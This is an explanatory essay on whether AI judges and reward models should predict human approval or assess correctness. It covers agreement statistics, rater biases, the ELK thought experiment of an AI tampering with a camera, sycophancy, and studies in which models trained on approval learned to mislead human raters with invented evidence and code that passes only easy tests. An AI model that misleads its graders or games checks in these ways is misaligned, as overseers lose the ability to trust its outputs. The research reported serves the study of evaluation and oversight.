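# Should AI judges predict human approval or assess correctness?

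## What is a model judge, and what can its verdict mean?

A model judge is a language model that grades or compares answers, usually ones written by other language models. Developers use model judges because much of what a chatbot produces (advice, summaries, explanations) has no answer key for a program to check against, and paying people to read all of it is slow and expensive. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) called the practice "LLM-as-a-judge" and found that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, agreed with human voters more than 80% of the time.

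The verdict is only a letter or a number, and the same letter can stand for different claims. Suppose a user asks, "A disease affects 1 person in 100, and a test for it gives the right result 90% of the time, for sick and healthy people alike. Someone picked at random tests positive. How likely are they to have the disease?"

Answer A is short and confidently worded. It gives 90%, on the grounds that the test is right nine times out of ten. Answer B is tentatively worded. It gives a figure of probably only about 8%, since most positive results will come from healthy people, and includes a suggestion to check the arithmetic. Answer B is right. Out of 1,000 people, 10 have the disease and 9 of them test positive. Of the 990 healthy people, 99 also test positive. So 9 of the 108 people who test positive, or 8.3%, have the disease.

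### How a judge reaches a verdict

To have a model judge this pair, an evaluator writes a prompt that contains the question, both answers and a criterion, and asks which answer is better. In their default prompt, Zheng and colleagues tell the model to act as an impartial judge and to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The model writes a short explanation and ends with A, B or a mark for a tie. An evaluator can instead show one answer at a time and ask for a score from 1 to 10, or show a longer list and ask for a ranking. Some evaluators also ask for suggestions on how to improve the answer. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) counts these suggestions as a separate output from the score and the explanation.

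Judges usually make the same choice whether they score answers separately or compare them side by side. Sun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeStealer*, turned the scores that several judges gave to single answers into pairwise choices, and compared these with the choices the same judges made when they saw both answers together. The two matched 88.7% of the time on average. The order of the answers can matter more than the format. When Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 two very similar answers and then swapped them, it gave the same verdict both times in only 65% of cases. They therefore ran each comparison twice and counted a win only if the same answer won in both orders.

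The evaluator may also add a reference answer, here "about 8.3%". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends this for factual tasks on which the judge may lack reliable knowledge. It can help even when the judge has that knowledge. In one of Zheng and colleagues' cases, GPT-4 judged two answers to a question about the total price of some books. The correct total was $280, but one answer gave $115 and the other $295. GPT-4's explanation listed the three subtotals correctly, as $100, $90 and $90, but added them up to $295, the figure in the second answer. When given the question without the two answers, GPT-4 got $280.

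The researchers measured the effect on ten mathematics questions, each judged in both orders. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 judgements with the default prompt, and in 6 when the same prompt also told it to solve the problem first. The number fell to 3 when GPT-4 solved the problem separately and the researchers pasted its solution into the prompt as the reference. Twenty judgements by a 2023 model are thin evidence about today's judges, but they show that solving a problem and grading answers to it are separate skills.

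### Reward models and AI feedback

A reward model also scores answers, but developers build it for a different job: they train another model on its scores. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual construction. Developers take a language model, add a small output layer that turns its internal state at the end of an answer into a single number, and train it on pairs of answers in which raters preferred one to the other. If R is the score, training on each pair lowers the quantity

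loss = −log σ(R(chosen) − R(rejected)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ turns the gap between the two scores into the probability that a rater would prefer the first answer. A gap of zero means an even chance. The formula uses only the gap, so a single score has no meaning on its own.

Suppose 70 of 100 raters prefer answer A on the disease question. The average loss is lowest when σ(gap) = 0.7, which means A's score is about 0.85 higher than B's. A reward model that fits its data perfectly therefore gives A, the wrong answer, the higher reward, and nothing in its training penalizes this.

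What a score means depends much more on where the labels came from than on the formula. Lambert also describes outcome reward models, which developers train on single answers marked right or wrong, and which output a probability that the answer is correct. A would then be labeled 0 and B would be labeled 1, whatever the raters thought. Developers can also keep the pairwise formula and train on pairs in which the "chosen" answer is the correct one.

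Sun and colleagues distinguish prompted judges from reward models by where the criterion comes from. A prompted judge receives its criterion in the prompt, so an evaluator can change it from one task to the next, while a reward model learns its criterion from training data and usually gives no explanation. The distinction has since become less clear, because some models share features of both. *RightDiff* (2026) lists these generative reward models as a separate category. They are trained for the task, as reward models are, but write out a judgement before giving a preference.

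AI feedback means using a model judge's verdicts, instead of human raters' verdicts, to train another model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method, raters compare answers, and developers fit a reward model to the comparisons and then train the chatbot to increase its reward. With AI feedback, a judge makes the comparisons. A judge that mistakenly picks A on the disease question distorts a score if the verdict is used in an evaluation, but pushes the next model towards confident answers of 90% if it is used in training.

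### Four things a verdict can report

A judge returns "B". That letter could be a report on any of four matters, and a different kind of evidence would refute each.

| What the verdict reports | Winner in the example | What would show the verdict to be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| What these raters would say | A, if 70 of 100 prefer it | A vote by such raters under the same conditions |
| What experts would say after careful checking | B | The experts' finding once they have checked |
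| Which answer is correct | B | The count of 9 in 108 |
| Which answer is better overall | B, for most purposes | An argument about what the user needed |

The word "these" in the first row matters because approval always belongs to some group under some conditions. If the same hundred people had a pencil and ten minutes, the majority might well switch to B, and that would be a different approval to predict.

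Experts would choose the correct answer here, B, but predicting their choice is a different task from assessing correctness. B would still be correct if every statistician voted for A. For some questions, such as unsolved problems in mathematics, one can predict what specialists would say even though nobody can yet establish the truth.

Correctness is also only part of an answer's quality. Suppose an answer C gives 8.3% and explains it using the thousand people. B and C are equally correct, but C is plainly better. A less correct answer can even be better overall. For example, a student might learn more from a sound method with a slip in its last line than from the right number alone. How much each of these things should count depends on what the answer is for, so any verdict on overall quality relies on some weighting, even if nobody wrote it down.

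Evaluators seldom state which of the four they want, and the prompts in common use differ. The default prompt of Zheng and colleagues asks for objectivity and lists accuracy as one of six factors, which reads like a request for overall quality. Yet their stated aim was to approximate human preferences, and they concede that the study combines accuracy, relevance and creativity into a single measure. A prompt from AlpacaEval, another widely used evaluation, asks for the best output "from a human perspective", which is much closer to a request to predict approval. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) uses both prompts in one training method.

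Predicting the crowd's vote and assessing correctness require different knowledge. To predict the vote on the disease question, a judge needs a model of the raters, including their mistakes. Many people take the test's accuracy for the answer, read quickly, and may mistake a hedge for ignorance. The judge doesn't need to be able to calculate the correct answer, 8.3%. To assess correctness, a judge needs the arithmetic but no knowledge of people. An evaluator that scores both judges against the crowd's votes will deny the point to the judge that did the arithmetic.

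Some developers openly build judges to predict human approval, by fine-tuning them on human verdicts. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) describes such a judge as a model trained to predict how humans evaluate. A judge that only follows a prompt is harder to classify. It has usually already been trained on human preferences, which Zheng and colleagues gave as a reason to expect GPT-4 to work as a stand-in for people.

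### The human simulator and the direct translator

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the non-profit Alignment Research Center, stated this contrast early and clearly. It describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system's predictor forecasts what the security camera will show if the system takes a given series of actions, and people approve or reject that plan after viewing the forecast footage. Some plans would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage would still look fine. But the predictor must somehow represent the tampering to forecast that footage accurately.

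So the designers add a reporter, a second output that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train it on simple cases where people can be confident of the answer, and hope it will also answer truthfully in hard ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator gives what a person should believe, by putting what the predictor has computed about the vault into human terms. The human simulator predicts what a person would believe after watching the footage.

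The human simulator and the direct translator give identical answers on the simple cases, so training on those cases does not favour either one. If the people who label the data make any mistakes, training favours the human simulator, because it reproduces the mistakes and the direct translator does not. Better labels are of limited help, because the reporter could simulate the better-informed people who produce them. Those people could include the person who planned the tampering, who knows more than an onlooker, or people who understand more with the help of an AI assistant.

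Penalising the simulator directly is also difficult. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the predictor's internal state as a random seed to pick a situation compatible with the footage, then describes that situation.

The disease question has the same structure on a small scale. The rater sees two answers and forms an impression, and the count of 9 in 108 corresponds to the diamond. A judge that simulates raters and a judge that reports its own finding return the same letter on easy questions, where raters vote for the right answer. On the disease question they return different letters, and the judge that simulates raters is rewarded for matching the majority vote.

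The comparison has two limits. First, the argument is a thought experiment with a deliberately severe standard, under which a training method fails if anyone can describe a plausible case that defeats it. It shows that training on human labels could produce a simulator, but Christiano and colleagues write that it is not obvious which of the two reporters training would find. Second, a direct translator is only as accurate as what it translates. A judge that gets the sum wrong and faithfully reports its result is still wrong about the answers. To hit the third target, a judge must have the knowledge and use it in the verdict. GPT-4 failed to use what it knew when it added 100, 90 and 90 to make 295.

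### Agreement rate and Cohen's kappa

Researchers evaluate a judge by comparing its verdicts with reference labels, which may come from crowd raters, experts, software tests or an answer key. The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of items on which two graders give the same verdict. This rate is hard to interpret on its own because graders can agree by chance. Two graders who guess at random agree half the time if the options are A and B, and a third of the time if they can also choose a tie.

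Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement rate and p_e is the rate that chance would produce if each grader kept using each verdict as often as before, but without regard to the item. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level.

The correction matters most when one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose that a judge and a rater each mark 100 answers as acceptable or unacceptable:

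| | Rater: acceptable | Rater: unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge: acceptable** | 91 | 4 |
| **Judge: unacceptable** | 4 | 1 |

The judge and the rater agree on 92 of 100 answers, only slightly more than chance would produce. Each accepts 95 answers, and two graders who did so at random would agree at a rate of 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905. Kappa is therefore (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16. The judge rejected only one of the five answers the rater rejected. A judge that accepted all 100 without reading them would have a higher raw agreement, 95%, but a kappa of 0.

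*Judge's Verdict* (2025) reports an average kappa of 0.801 between pairs of human annotators, on 1,994 items with three annotations each, and 0.806 for GPT-4.5. Kappa values are safest to compare within one dataset because they change with the mix of verdicts. The usual labels for them ("substantial", "almost perfect") are rules of thumb with no evidence behind them.

Kappa corrects only for chance agreement. If the judge and the rater both wrongly choose A on the disease question, the match raises the agreement rate and also counts in the judge's favour in kappa. No statistic computed only from their two sets of verdicts can detect this shared error.

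## How did agreement with humans become the standard test?

A 2023 comparison did much to make model judges accepted. Zheng and colleagues wanted to rank chatbots by how much people liked their answers, without paying people to vote each time. To test whether GPT-4 could replace the voters, they compared how often it agreed with the voters with how often the voters agreed with one another.

### The MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena results

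The votes came from two sources, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena. For MT-Bench, the researchers wrote 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories, from writing to mathematics. Six models answered them, and 58 raters cast about 3,000 votes comparing pairs of answers. The raters were mostly graduate students, whom Zheng and colleagues count as experts because they were more skilled than average crowd workers. They saw nearly the same instructions as GPT-4 and, for some mathematics and reasoning questions, a reference solution. Chatbot Arena is a public website where anyone can put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The researchers sampled 3,000 of its votes.

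The table shows the agreement rates they found.

| Who agrees with whom | Ties included | Ties left out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a rater, MT-Bench first questions | 66% | 85% |
| Two raters, MT-Bench first questions | 63% | 81% |
| GPT-4 and a rater, MT-Bench follow-ups | 66% | 85% |
| Two raters, MT-Bench follow-ups | 67% | 82% |
| GPT-4 and a voter, Chatbot Arena | 64% | 87% |
| Two graders who guess | 33% | 50% |

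The well-known result, 85% against 81%, comes from the right-hand column, which leaves out ties. This removed 36% of the comparisons between GPT-4 and the raters on the first questions. Some counted as ties because a rater saw no difference between the answers, and others because GPT-4 failed to give the same verdict when the order of the answers changed. The 85% therefore describes GPT-4 only where its verdict was stable. With ties included, GPT-4 is three points ahead of the raters on the first questions and one point behind on the follow-ups.

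Agreement also rose with the gap in quality between the two models being compared, from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. The six models ranged from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, which had no training as a chatbot, so many of the pairs were easy to judge. An evaluator choosing between two similar models should expect agreement closer to 70%.

Zheng and colleagues explain how GPT-4 could agree with people more than they agree with each other, using the example of three raters who vote A, A and B. Only one of the three possible pairs of raters agrees, but a judge that picks A agrees with two of the three raters. Any judge that usually sides with the majority has the same advantage. On the first questions, with ties left out, a single rater matched the majority 90% of the time, and the researchers take this as the ceiling for a judge. GPT-4's 85% puts it between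 a typical rater and a perfect predictor of the majority.

### What the comparison licensed

When judging models this unequal on these questions, GPT-4 agreed with a graduate student about as often as two students agreed with each other. This finding is useful to an evaluator who would have been content with one student's vote on similar comparisons, and it fits Zheng and colleagues' claim that GPT-4 approximates human preferences. It doesn't show how often GPT-4 or the students were right.

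The paper's opening example contains a mistake of this kind. A user asks how the Federal Reserve's bond purchases affect daily life. LLaMA-13B repeats itself, while Vicuna-13B, a chatbot the researchers made by training LLaMA-13B on users' conversations, gives three tidy examples. One is that the purchases may make mortgages more expensive, which is backwards, since buying bonds tends to push interest rates down. GPT-4 prefers Vicuna's answer, as most people surely would, but it also calls the answer accurate.

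A further experiment shows that the agreement rate depends little on a judge's ability to assess answers. Zheng and colleagues trained Vicuna-13B to predict votes directly, using 20,000 votes from Chatbot Arena. The training rewarded whatever mix of substance and surface features earns votes. Before it, Vicuna was nearly useless as a judge, and gave the same verdict at most 16% of the time when the order of the two answers was swapped. Afterwards, it matched 85.5% of the votes, excluding ties, compared with 87% for GPT-4, a far more capable model.

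### The case for human agreement

There is still a strong case for the standard, because people use chatbots and an answer key can leave out most of what they care about. When Zheng and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B on only 3,000 conversations, its score on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of knowledge, rose only from 35.2 to 37.3. Its MT-Bench score, which GPT-4 awarded on a scale of 10, rose from 2.74 to 5.95. The researchers attributed this to the model learning a style that gets higher ratings from GPT-4 and, roughly, from people too. But a user who wants a readable answer to their question has good reason to care about style.

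Many tasks have no answer key. For example, one MT-Bench question asks for an engaging travel blog post about Hawaii. Nobody can list the correct posts in advance, and counting the words a post shares with a reference answer would be a poor measure of whether it is engaging. It is hard to say what an evaluator should use here instead of readers' verdicts.

Agreement is also cheap to measure. Zheng and colleagues paid their raters $20 for 20 questions, and at that rate three raters could label 100 questions for $300. Even a small sample is enough to identify a broken judge. Of the 54 judges in *Judge's Verdict*, the weakest, a version of Llama with one billion parameters, had a kappa of 0.005 with the human raters. Researchers can reject that judge without establishing the right answers, because raters are right most of the time on ordinary questions and a judge that is also right must agree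 with them often. Low agreement is therefore a serious warning, even where high agreement would do little to show that a judge is correct.

### Large differences between tasks

The MT-Bench result covered one kind of task. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) tested how well it held for other kinds. They assembled JUDGE-BENCH from 20 existing datasets of human judgments on more than 70,000 items, and had 11 models judge the same items. Where the raters' original instructions were still available, they used them as the models' prompts.

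GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, had an average kappa of 0.28 on datasets where the verdict was a category. Its kappa was 0.84 on one test of whether answers follow instructions, but below zero on ratings of how safe a chatbot's replies were. For some datasets, the researchers also estimated what a person could achieve, by comparing single raters with the pooled verdict of all raters.

| Task (dataset) | GPT-4o's kappa | A single rater's kappa |
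|---|---|---|
| Factual consistency of summaries (QAGS) | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Replies in casual conversation (Persona Chat) | 0.24 | 0.88 |
| Replies in conversation on set topics (Topical Chat) | 0.05 | 0.58 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations (DICES-990) | −0.24 | 0.27 |

GPT-4o nearly matches a person on the first task but does far worse on the second, where people agree easily. Models often declined to give a verdict and the researchers substituted random ones, which explains some of the low safety scores. But random verdicts would give a kappa of about 0, so they can't explain a kappa of −0.24.

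On tasks with graded scores, all the models also agreed more closely with non-experts than with experts. Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that non-experts may rely more on surface features, which models pick up easily, though they call this speculative. They advise validating a judge against human verdicts on each task before using it there. By that standard, the 85% agreement on MT-Bench isn't enough to justify using a model to judge medical advice.

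### The alternative annotator test

Even with the right data, an evaluator has to decide how much agreement is enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, point out that no accepted threshold exists and that many studies using model verdicts don't measure agreement with people. Their test compares the judge with each human rater instead of relying on an agreement threshold. It needs at least three raters and, in most cases, 50 to 100 items.

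1. Leave out one rater. On each item, work out what share of the remaining raters agree with the judge, and what share agree with the rater who was left out.
2. Find the proportion of items on which the judge did at least as well as that rater (call it J), and the proportion on which the rater did at least as well as the judge (call it R). A tie counts towards both.
3. Test whether J is greater than R − ε by more than chance would explain. If it is, the judge wins against that rater.
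4. Repeat this for every rater, with a statistical correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose three raters all choose A, the wrong answer, on the disease question, and the judge correctly chooses B. The evaluator leaves out each rater in turn and compares both that rater and the judge with the other two. Each time, the left-out rater agrees with both and the judge agrees with neither, so the judge loses all three comparisons.

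The cost parameter, ε, accounts for a model being cheaper and faster than a person. Calderon and colleagues recommend 0.2 when the judge would replace experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers. With ε at 0.2, a judge with J = 0.75 can win against a rater with R = 0.90, given enough items, because 0.75 is more than 0.90 − 0.2 = 0.70. A judge that passes is therefore good enough given the savings, but it can still match the group less well than the people it replaces.

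Whether a model passes depends heavily on ε. When the researchers varied ε for four models on ten datasets, nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset once ε exceeded 0.3, and nearly all failed below 0.05. The recommended values are also most lenient where the judge would replace experts. Experts cost more, so this makes sense as a budget decision, but saving money is not evidence that the judge's verdicts are right.

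At the recommended settings, at least one model passed on nine of the ten datasets with some form of prompting. MT-Bench was one of the harder ones. With a plain prompt, none of the six models tested, including GPT-4o, beat any of the three MT-Bench raters in the sample. This is awkward for the dataset that launched the standard, but I would not read much into it, because each item had only about two verdicts and "the remaining raters" usually meant one person. Calderon and colleagues also prove that when verdicts are categories, the best possible judge predicts the majority vote. This judge never loses, even on items where the majority is wrong, because it ties with a left-out rater who voted with the majority and has more support among the remaining raters than one who did not.

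### Human-like and super-consistent judges

*Judge's Verdict* adds a distinction between judges that agree with people about as much as people agree with each other and judges that agree with people more than that. Each item has a question, a reference answer and a model's answer. Three human experts and 54 model judges scored the model's answer 0, 0.5 or 1 for how well it matched the reference.

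The researchers, from the chip company NVIDIA, first required each judge's scores to have a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average of the human scores. Of the 54 judges, 36 passed. Correlation alone isn't enough, because a judge that marked every answer 0.3 points too low would still correlate perfectly. The second step therefore uses kappa:

z = (judge's average kappa with the humans − average kappa between humans) / standard deviation of the kappas between humans.

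A judge with z between −1 and 1 counts as "human-like", and 23 did. Four had a z above 1 and count as "super-consistent".

The difference between the human-like and super-consistent judges is small. The top judge had a kappa of 0.813, compared with 0.801 between humans, and the standard deviation is calculated from only three numbers, one for each pair of raters. If the cut-off were 1.5 standard deviations instead of 1, all four super-consistent judges would be classed as human-like.

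The researchers suggest that super-consistent judges may find the right mark more reliably than any one person, or may oversimplify cases on which people reasonably differ. They acknowledge that the benchmark can't show which is true. Scores at the other end of the ranking are ambiguous too. GPT-5-chat had a kappa of only 0.720 and failed the second step, while the much older Llama 3 70B reached 0.811. GPT-5-chat may have marked badly, or it may have caught errors that the raters missed, and either would lower its score.

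### Raters as the authority

All these tests score a judge by how well it matches the raters' verdicts. This makes sense for preferences, since people are best placed to report what they prefer, and Zheng and colleagues call human evaluation the gold standard for assessing human preferences. Later studies applied the same method to questions people can get wrong. In one of Calderon and colleagues' datasets, six undergraduates marked features of skin lesions in photographs, such as an irregular border. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro won against all six, which meant it matched the students' shared view well enough to replace one of them. A dermatologist would still have to say whether that view was correct.

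Calderon and colleagues would prefer labels from expert consensus or extensive checking, but they assume these are usually too expensive to get, so they use the raters' collective verdict instead. Where trusted labels do exist, they recommend using those in place of the other raters' verdicts and setting ε to zero. Bavaresco and colleagues are more worried about relying on raters, because people and models may agree as a result of shared biases. They say that for some tasks the raters need validating too.

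## What do human raters reward besides truth?

Raters can be the authority on correctness only if they notice errors. Several research groups have tested whether they do by comparing their judgments with a stricter check, such as an answer key, software tests or a slower reading of the same text. Raters usually prefer a true answer to a false one when the two are otherwise similar. But they also reward a confident tone and agreement with the user, and they think better of a model with a good reputation.

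### Confident wording and missed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, ran two experiments with crowd raters recruited through Prolific. In the first, one group scored 900 texts from 1 to 5 on whatever criteria they thought important. The texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, mostly written by language models. Another group marked the same texts for ten kinds of error, such as factual mistakes, repetition and refusing a reasonable request. The researchers estimated that refusals lowered the overall score most, while factual errors and misreporting of material in the request lowered it much less.

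This estimate relies on the raters to find the errors, so the next experiment tested whether they could. Five models wrote 1,500 texts, many of them under a hidden instruction. One instruction was to answer authoritatively and persuasively, as if the model knew the subject well. Another was to be cautious and uncertain, as if the subject were unfamiliar. The raters saw only the request and the text, and were told to check facts on Google or Wikipedia. A hidden instruction might also change how many errors a text actually contains, so the researchers carefully labelled 300 texts themselves for each kind of error.

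| Hidden instruction | Factual errors, crowd | Factual errors, researchers | Irrelevant content, crowd | Irrelevant content, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 6.3% | 10.2% |
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% | 14.6% | 14.6% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 3.9% | 5.3% |

The crowd raters found the assertive texts the most accurate of the three groups, while the researchers found them the least accurate. Even if every factual error the raters marked was real, they caught only a little over half of the errors in the cautious texts, about a fifth in the ordinary ones and fewer than one in ten in the assertive ones. They agreed with the researchers much more on irrelevant content, which a reader can see without looking anything up.

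The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. The researchers knew what they were testing for, and they concede that their own labels are not strictly unbiased. Pooling the raters' verdicts may also have widened the gap. The first experiment used the most common verdict of four raters, so an error that only one of them noticed counted as missed. The researchers describe the second set-up as similar. Pooling could explain part of the overall shortfall, but not why the raters marked fewer errors in the texts that contained more.

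A separate group of raters scored how assertive each text was. These scores had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality, where 1 would be a perfect match, and the figure for complex language was 0.53. Hosking and colleagues say it is hard to tell which way the influence runs, since a good text may strike people as assertive because it is good. The hidden instructions offer some help here. Texts written under the assertive instruction got slightly higher quality ratings than ordinary ones, and texts written under the cautious instruction got the lowest. But the cautious instruction also raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and raters have good reason to mark a refusal down. (The table above leaves refusals out.)

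Raters don't fully separate accuracy from quality, even when asked about each one. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues included some texts that answered a different request from the one shown. Raters correctly scored these lower than the text beside them more than 97% of the time. But they also marked these texts as less factual and more self-contradictory, although neither property depends on the request. The researchers suspect that raters form a first impression of a text, which then affects every other mark they give it.

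### Agreement with the user

Researchers use the word sycophancy for a model's habit of seeking approval in unwanted ways, for example by telling users what they already believe. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for its source in 15,000 comparisons from a dataset that the AI company Anthropic had collected to train its assistants. They had GPT-4 describe each pair of answers on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's views. They then predicted the rater's choice from those features:

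P(A preferred) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is +1 if answer A shows more of the feature, −1 if B does, and 0 if neither does. Each α is that feature's weight, estimated from the data, and σ is the function from the reward-model formula.

The formula predicted 71.3% of choices it had not been fitted to, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to win. No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, so the effect of agreement was modest. GPT-4, a 2023 model, assigned the labels, so the truthfulness result depends on their accuracy.

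In another experiment, Sharma and colleagues had raters compare an answer that corrected a user's mistaken belief with a well-written answer that confirmed it. Raters tended to prefer the correction, but not reliably, and reward models showed the same pattern. The researchers also used the reward model behind Claude 2, then Anthropic's assistant, to pick the best of many candidate answers. The chosen answers were more truthful when the model's input began with a conversation in which the user explicitly asked for the truth. So the model could distinguish truthful answers to some extent, but its ordinary scores reflected this ability less.

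These leanings may have influenced the finished assistants. Sharma and colleagues tested five assistants whose developers had used human feedback, and all five tended to adapt their answers to the user. When the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%. This doesn't prove that the raters' preferences were the cause, because optimizing answers against the Claude 2 reward model increased some forms of sycophancy and decreased others.

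More recent work suggests that raters' overall preference for agreement overstates the problem. Agreeing with a user is a fault only if the user is wrong or the agreement is excessive. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) accounts for whether the user's claim was valid in three datasets, including Chatbot Arena votes and the Anthropic data. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest margins often came where agreement was appropriate.

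### Training a model on approval

A modest bias matters more once developers train a model to exploit it. For the human part of their last experiment, Sharma and colleagues explicitly told a model to write deceptive answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model would learn to mislead people without that instruction, just because its training rewarded approval.

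They chose two tasks for which they could determine correctness without asking their raters. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (somewhat under 4,000 words), and the answer key came from three to five people who had read them with no time limit. In the programming task, a model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed all of its tests, which averaged 34.

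The researchers trained small, 7-billion-parameter models on rewards that stood in for human approval. For the reading task they tried two reward models, a "task-specific" one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and a "general" one trained on Chatbot Arena votes. For the programming task they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This roughly imitated raters, who in a pilot study usually checked a program with two or three simple tests of their own.

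People then judged the models' output from before and after the training, on 250 questions for each task, without knowing which model had produced it. The reading task had 35 raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who could see the passage and had three minutes to decide. The programming task had 10 computer science or electronic engineering students, who had ten minutes and could run the program. The researchers had dropped candidates who did badly in a trial round, and paid more for correct verdicts.

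| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness barely improved. On the reading task with the task-specific reward, the raters ended up performing worse than chance.

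Raters used the full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after the model's training. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so laziness doesn't explain their additional errors. Between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the task and reward, made more errors after the training, so the increase didn't come from a few gullible people.

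The raters' written comments show what training changed. Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the trained one invented more convincing quotations and statistics, and it stopped switching sides halfway through an argument. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so raters had to rely on their own tests. In one case, a rater was completely confident in a program that passed all four of their tests but only 26.8% of the full test set.

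In the programming task, a rater's verdict correlated more strongly with whether a program passed the two easiest tests (0.59) than with whether it was correct (0.49). The correlation between two raters' verdicts was 0.63. Validating a judge against these raters would therefore favor one that ran only the two easiest tests over one that assessed correctness perfectly.

As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness and had raters judge the results on 160 of the questions. Correctness improved, and the share of wrong answers that raters accepted rose much less. This suggests that the reward caused the problem, rather than training in general. The researchers note that they tested only two kinds of task, raters of one skill level, and right-or-wrong verdicts.

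### The dispute over the training set-up

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll re-examined the code and found that training on the reading task cut every story off after 482 tokens. GPT-4o judged the remaining text insufficient to answer about 86% to 88% of the questions. The reward models didn't see the story at all. Under these conditions, a model can learn to sound right but not to be right more often. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, their models gave the same letter about 98% of the time.

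They then corrected the set-up for the general reward by giving the whole story to both the model and the reward model, switching to the newer Llama 3.1, and having the model reason before answering. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas the original training had left it at about 50%. When they cut the story again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. In their repeat of the original experiment, accuracy had fallen as the reward rose. It did not fall here, so the cuts alone don't explain the original pattern.

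The programming task has a milder version of the same fault, with roughly a third of the problem descriptions cut short. In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a longer version of their critique, Chandna and colleagues write that they would be somewhat surprised if the missing text explained most of the effect in that task. They re-ran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the study with human raters.

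In the same article, the original researchers reply that truncation is common in widely used training software. They say they withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, to imitate supervisors who have no time to check long sources. They maintain that the misleading behaviour was unintended, but accept that people may disagree about what counts as unintended.

The critique seriously weakens the claim that ordinary training makes models this misleading, because a developer who wanted correct answers would be unlikely to hide the text from both the model and its grader. But it concerns how the misleading answers were produced, and it mostly leaves the findings about raters intact. People with the passage in front of them still accepted between 65% and 70% of the trained models' wrong answers.

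### Expectations about the model

A rater may also bring an opinion of the model to the task. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people each work with one of six models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 and from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Sonnet 4. Participants first read a page that introduced a model from the same family and gave its scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. A third read about the model they would use, a third about a stronger one, and a third about a weaker one. Everyone then used their assigned model to recreate a picture, write a message applying for a sales job, and invent funny acronyms.

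Before using the model, people who had read a description of a stronger model rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, and people who had read a description of a weaker one rated it at 4.79. Using the model narrowed this gap but did not close it. The quality of the finished work depended on which model people had actually used, and the description had no detectable effect on it.

Morabito and colleagues looked at what predicted changes in each participant's opinion, using one questionnaire on usefulness and ease of use and another on intelligence. Each additional standard deviation in how well the model met a participant's expectations predicted an improvement of about half a standard deviation in their opinion (0.47 and 0.50). Feeling more capable of working with the model had a similar effect (0.47 and 0.36). The quality of the work had almost no effect (−0.01 and 0.11, neither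 distinguishable from zero).

Quality may still matter to users. GPT-5 graded the finished work, and its grades correlated with those of human raters at only about 0.30. The human raters agreed no better with one another. A measure this noisy could easily hide a moderate effect. Participants also rated a model after one session, which is a different task from choosing between two answers. Chatbot Arena's anonymous voting removes the influence of a model's name, but a voter who recognizes the model's style may still have expectations.

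### The GPT-4o update and the Llama 4 variant

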